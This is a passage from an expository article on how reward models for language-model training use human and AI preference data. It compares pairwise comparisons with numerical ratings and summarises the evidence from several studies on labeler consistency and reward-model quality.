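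The KL penalty, by contrast, became almost negligible. Its weight was 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They also found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain meant roughly quadrupling the divergence.

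| Paper | What labelers did | What the reward model used | What it did not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four texts | The pick | Any order among the other three (never recorded) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Marked their confidence that one of two summaries was better | The favored summary | Degree of confidence |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rated each output, then ranked four to nine | Pairs taken from the ranking | Ratings and ties |
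| Bai and colleagues | Chose one of two replies and gave a strength | The chosen reply | Strength, and the weakest preferences |

So labelers compared pairs in only two of the four papers, and in those two they were asked for more than a choice. "Pairwise comparison" describes the training data for most of the reward models better than it describes the labelers' task.

### After 2022

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method as InstructGPT and released it in November 2022. Its success gave other companies an obvious method to copy, and one that required little extra computing. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

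Much of the material was public too. Ziegler and colleagues had released code and some of their labels, and Stiennon and colleagues had released all their comparisons. Anthropic had released its helpfulness data and later added its harmlessness data. A record with a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer is easy to reuse. Bai and colleagues added OpenAI's summary comparisons to their own data and found that one reward model could learn both tasks without doing worse at either. From 2023, Direct Preference Optimization let people train on the same records without reinforcement learning, which made preference training practical for smaller groups.

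In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced some human labelers with a language model. The model reads a written principle and two answers, then chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic used these choices for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. AI labels are far cheaper than human ones, but they carry the labeling model's biases into the next model. Both kinds of label are pairwise comparisons, and a reward model can train on a mixture of them.

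Ordinary users supply comparisons as well. ChatGPT occasionally shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, though major companies also employ full-time staff to make such judgments (Cai and Li, 2025). Users know best what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read both answers. *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li's paper, proposes drawing the two answers from models of unequal quality. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who chooses it 54% of the time is only a fifth as far above the 50% expected by chance, and the company can discard that person's choices. The basic version assumes that all attentive users would prefer the stronger model equally often, so someone with unusual tastes could look careless.

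It is harder to say how much of a leading model's training still depends on comparisons in 2026. The recent textbook and lecture mentioned earlier describe comparisons as the usual data for reward models, but a company could train all its reward models on comparisons and use those models for only a small part of its reinforcement learning. Any percentage would also depend on whether one counted judgments, computing time or effect on the finished model.

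Automatic checking is the clearest competitor to pairwise comparison. A program can test whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs properly, so nobody has to compare two attempts. For its R1 model, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to reward correct answers to reasoning problems, and reward models trained on preference pairs for general requests. Rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score an answer, compete more directly with comparisons because they also work for open-ended requests. The use of comparisons has probably declined most in mathematics and programming, and least where quality is a matter of tone or taste.

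## Why comparisons and not ratings: the stated reasons and the evidence

OpenAI's labelers gave every InstructGPT output a rating from 1 to 7, yet the reward model learned only from their rankings. OpenAI's researchers had preferred comparisons since 2017, mainly because they believed that people compare outputs more consistently than they rate them. They usually gave this reason in a sentence or a footnote. Later studies support this belief only in part, and two found that reward models trained on ratings were better than those trained on comparisons.

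### The reasons given

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, made the longest argument for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his AI control blog that the website Arbital republished. The essay is undated but probably came before the 2017 experiments, because it treats learning from human comparisons as an untried idea, and Arbital created its page for another post from the blog, *Reward engineering*, in January 2016.

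Christiano imagined scoring an AI system's action between 0 and 1. He found this hard because his judgment depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. A clumsy summary, for example, might get 0.8 if a weak model wrote it and 0.3 if a strong one did. In a comparison, the judge sees an alternative and does not have to imagine one.

Christiano also thought that ratings have to meet two conflicting requirements. To reward small improvements, a judge has to give slightly better outputs slightly higher scores, but then the scores must be extremely consistent or random variation will hide the differences. If two answers deserve 0.60 and 0.62, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse answer will get the higher score about 44% of the time. He expected comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

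Christiano and colleagues later wrote that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Ziegler and colleagues reported in a footnote that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number. Neither paper gave figures, and none of the five main papers seems to have published a measurement of human consistency in both formats. Ouyang and colleagues were well placed to make one, since their labelers both rated and ranked the same outputs.

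Stiennon and colleagues relied on outside evidence for their choice of comparisons, citing ACUTE-EVAL in a footnote. In this 2019 method for evaluating dialogue systems, people read two conversations and choose the better speaker. It was designed to find the better of two finished systems, which an evaluator can do by averaging over many conversations. But a reward model has to score individual outputs, most of which appear in only one comparison, so a format that works well for evaluation may not be the best for training.

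The last reason is that reading a long prompt takes time, so it is efficient to collect several judgments from each reading. That supports showing labelers several outputs together, but it applies whether they compare the outputs or rate them.

### What the 2017 test measured

The 2017 paper tested both formats, but a program that knew the true reward gave all the answers. For comparisons, it picked which of two clips had the higher reward, and for ratings, it gave a clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, with 700 answers each, comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, the formats performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better.

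The program's scores contained no errors, so the test measured how easily a network learns from each format, not how consistently people use it. Christiano and colleagues thought comparisons worked better on the robot tasks because the rewards varied so much in size. They had trained the network to minimize squared error, which gives large values far more influence. A 10% error on a reward of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% error on a reward of 1. The Atari games avoided this problem because each reward had been reduced to little more than its sign. Human ratings from 1 to 7 vary far less than the robot rewards did, so the robot result is weak evidence against using such ratings.

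In tests with artificial judgments, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons "almost as useful" as numerical ratings. If ratings are at least as good when nobody makes mistakes, the case for comparisons depends on how people compare and rate in practice.

### Are people more consistent when they compare?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 100 paid online workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to give every item a number or to say which item in each pair should have the higher number. To measure errors the same way for both groups, they converted the numbers into choices. The item with the higher number counted as the worker's choice, and a tie counted as half an error.

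| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
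| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks. Some of the time may have been saved because one answer covered two items. Accuracy improved most for distances between cities, which many people cannot estimate in miles even if they know which of two is longer. Judging a chatbot's answer is more like judging a tagline or a search result. Those two tasks have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing reduced it by only 2 and 5 percentage points.

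A comparison also carries less information than a number, so a lower error rate per answer does not guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore pooled the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks and estimated a value for each item. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three. They also gave much more accurate estimates of distances, with a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33 for ratings, and slightly more accurate ones for piano notes. For spelling mistakes the two formats were nearly equal, with an error of 0.350 for ratings and 0.358 for comparisons.

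They found mathematically that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on how much data is collected. They advised trying both formats on a few items with known answers. That is difficult for open-ended requests to a chatbot, where the nearest thing to a known answer is a researcher's opinion.

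Judging translations is closer to what chatbot labelers do. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students rate 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compare the same translations in 400 pairs. The students agreed with one another about equally in the two formats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ratings scored 0.23 and comparisons 0.24.

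Adjusting for some raters being harsher than others raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. The researchers had no similar correction for comparisons. When they also dropped the people who contradicted themselves most, agreement reached 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. But this left only 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 people who made comparisons, and the researchers used a different cutoff for each group. When they instead dropped the most disputed translations, comparisons were slightly ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32. The 0.51 figure therefore shows that selected raters can be reliable, not that rating is generally more reliable than comparison.

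Kreutzer and colleagues also showed people some items twice, which tests the 2017 claim more directly. People agreed with their own earlier answers more when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Participants also found comparing slightly easier (5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for rating). Raters struggled mainly to weigh different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad.

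### When the formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for the same chatbot answers. These judgments came from people and from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 human cases and 58% of 42,000 AI cases.

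In 45% of all human cases, one format produced a tie and the other picked a winner, which accounts for most of the 59% that differed. The formats picked opposite winners in 14% of human cases and 9% of AI cases. Overall agreement was poor. Human ratings and comparisons matched 41% of the time, and would have matched 33% of the time if they had been unrelated, given how often each result occurred. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 42% and 38%.

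Judges also seemed to weigh different qualities in each format. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the same one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. The correlation is this high partly because the same people gave both judgments in the same session and the researchers combined several people's answers. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons independently.

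Even so, comparisons revealed differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. This supports Christiano's argument about small improvements, at least for a five-point scale.

### Which format trains the better model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to improve a translation system. The ratings raised the system's score by 1.1 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and the comparisons raised it by 0.8. With simulated judgments, the gains were 1.2 for ratings and 0.8 for comparisons, so human reliability cannot fully explain the gap. This is the reverse of the 2017 robot test's result, possibly because Kreutzer and colleagues had put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which avoids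 the problem of widely varying rewards.

Ratings need careful raters. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve translations of product titles with 148,000 star ratings from the users of an online shop. It failed, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5's judgments to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. People judged the picks against answers from a stronger OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the reward model trained on ratings gave the larger gain, 5.0 points against 4.3. That difference is too small to mean much on 553 test requests, but the large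 advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared. A public ranking based on comparisons, such as Chatbot Arena's, may therefore favor models trained on comparisons.

The test was also uneven, because the researchers collected 46,500 comparisons for $600 but only 24,600 ratings for $150. They paid for two judgments of each pair because GPT-3.5 sometimes chose a different answer when they swapped the order.

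Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, ran a better-controlled test by collecting both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers, usually with at least three people judging each pair. They then trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must identify the better of two answers.

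| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons without strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

To account for the strength of each preference, they multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has much the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often. When they trained on comparisons alone, requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores for stronger preferences did not improve the result, which stayed at 91.5.

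Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points even though the benchmark consists of comparisons, and using both gave the best result. The gaps are small and come from one benchmark, so they do not show that ratings are generally better, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that comparisons are clearly superior for training. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that converting ratings into comparisons gave relatively poor training data, so a company that wants both formats probably has to collect both.

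The choice of format matters for AI judges too. Wang and colleagues trained Llama to read two answers together and name the better one. The best version reached 90.0, below the reward models that scored each answer separately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-purpose models used as judges without this training, scored 86.7 and 84.2. These are all 2024 models, and newer judges may do better.

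An AI judge that compares answers can also show position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding of 25% to 75% position bias in GPT-4 and Claude. Their own human annotators chose the second answer only about 5 percentage points more often than the first. Rating one answer at a time avoids this problem but can produce too many ties. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 rated most answers 5 or 6, and 57% of its pairs received equal ratings.

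### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two outputs does not record how much better the chosen one is. Christiano knew this when he wrote his essay but thought the loss was acceptable for most of the uses he had in mind. He proposed training a system in a game against itself, where the side whose output the judge prefers wins. If training converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium. This means that for any alternative to one of the system's outputs, there is some plausible third output against which the system's output does better than the alternative.

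That reassurance applies to choosing among outputs for one request, but not when training has to trade one request off against another, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling correction and dangerous medical advice. The 2017 method also did not use Christiano's game. Wang and colleagues gained 1.2 points by weighting comparisons, which suggests that the strength of a preference is worth recording, and labelers can give it without rating each output separately.

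A choice also does not show whether both outputs are bad. If both answers recommend dangerous doses of a drug and a labeler picks the less dangerous one, the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent answers. A tie is just as ambiguous, as Kreutzer and colleagues pointed out. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both answers as invalid, but left those judgments out of the training data. The Bradley-Terry model cannot use them because it depends only on differences between scores.

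Ratings can provide a minimum standard. Google's LaMDA, a conversational model from 2022, learned from crowdworkers' judgments of individual replies, including whether each one was sensible and safe. It could discard any candidate reply whose predicted safety fell below a fixed threshold. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a news summarizer, with a reward learned from human ratings of summaries. Ziegler and colleagues, working at the same time, used larger models and more tasks, but said that Böhm and colleagues had studied news summaries in more detail.
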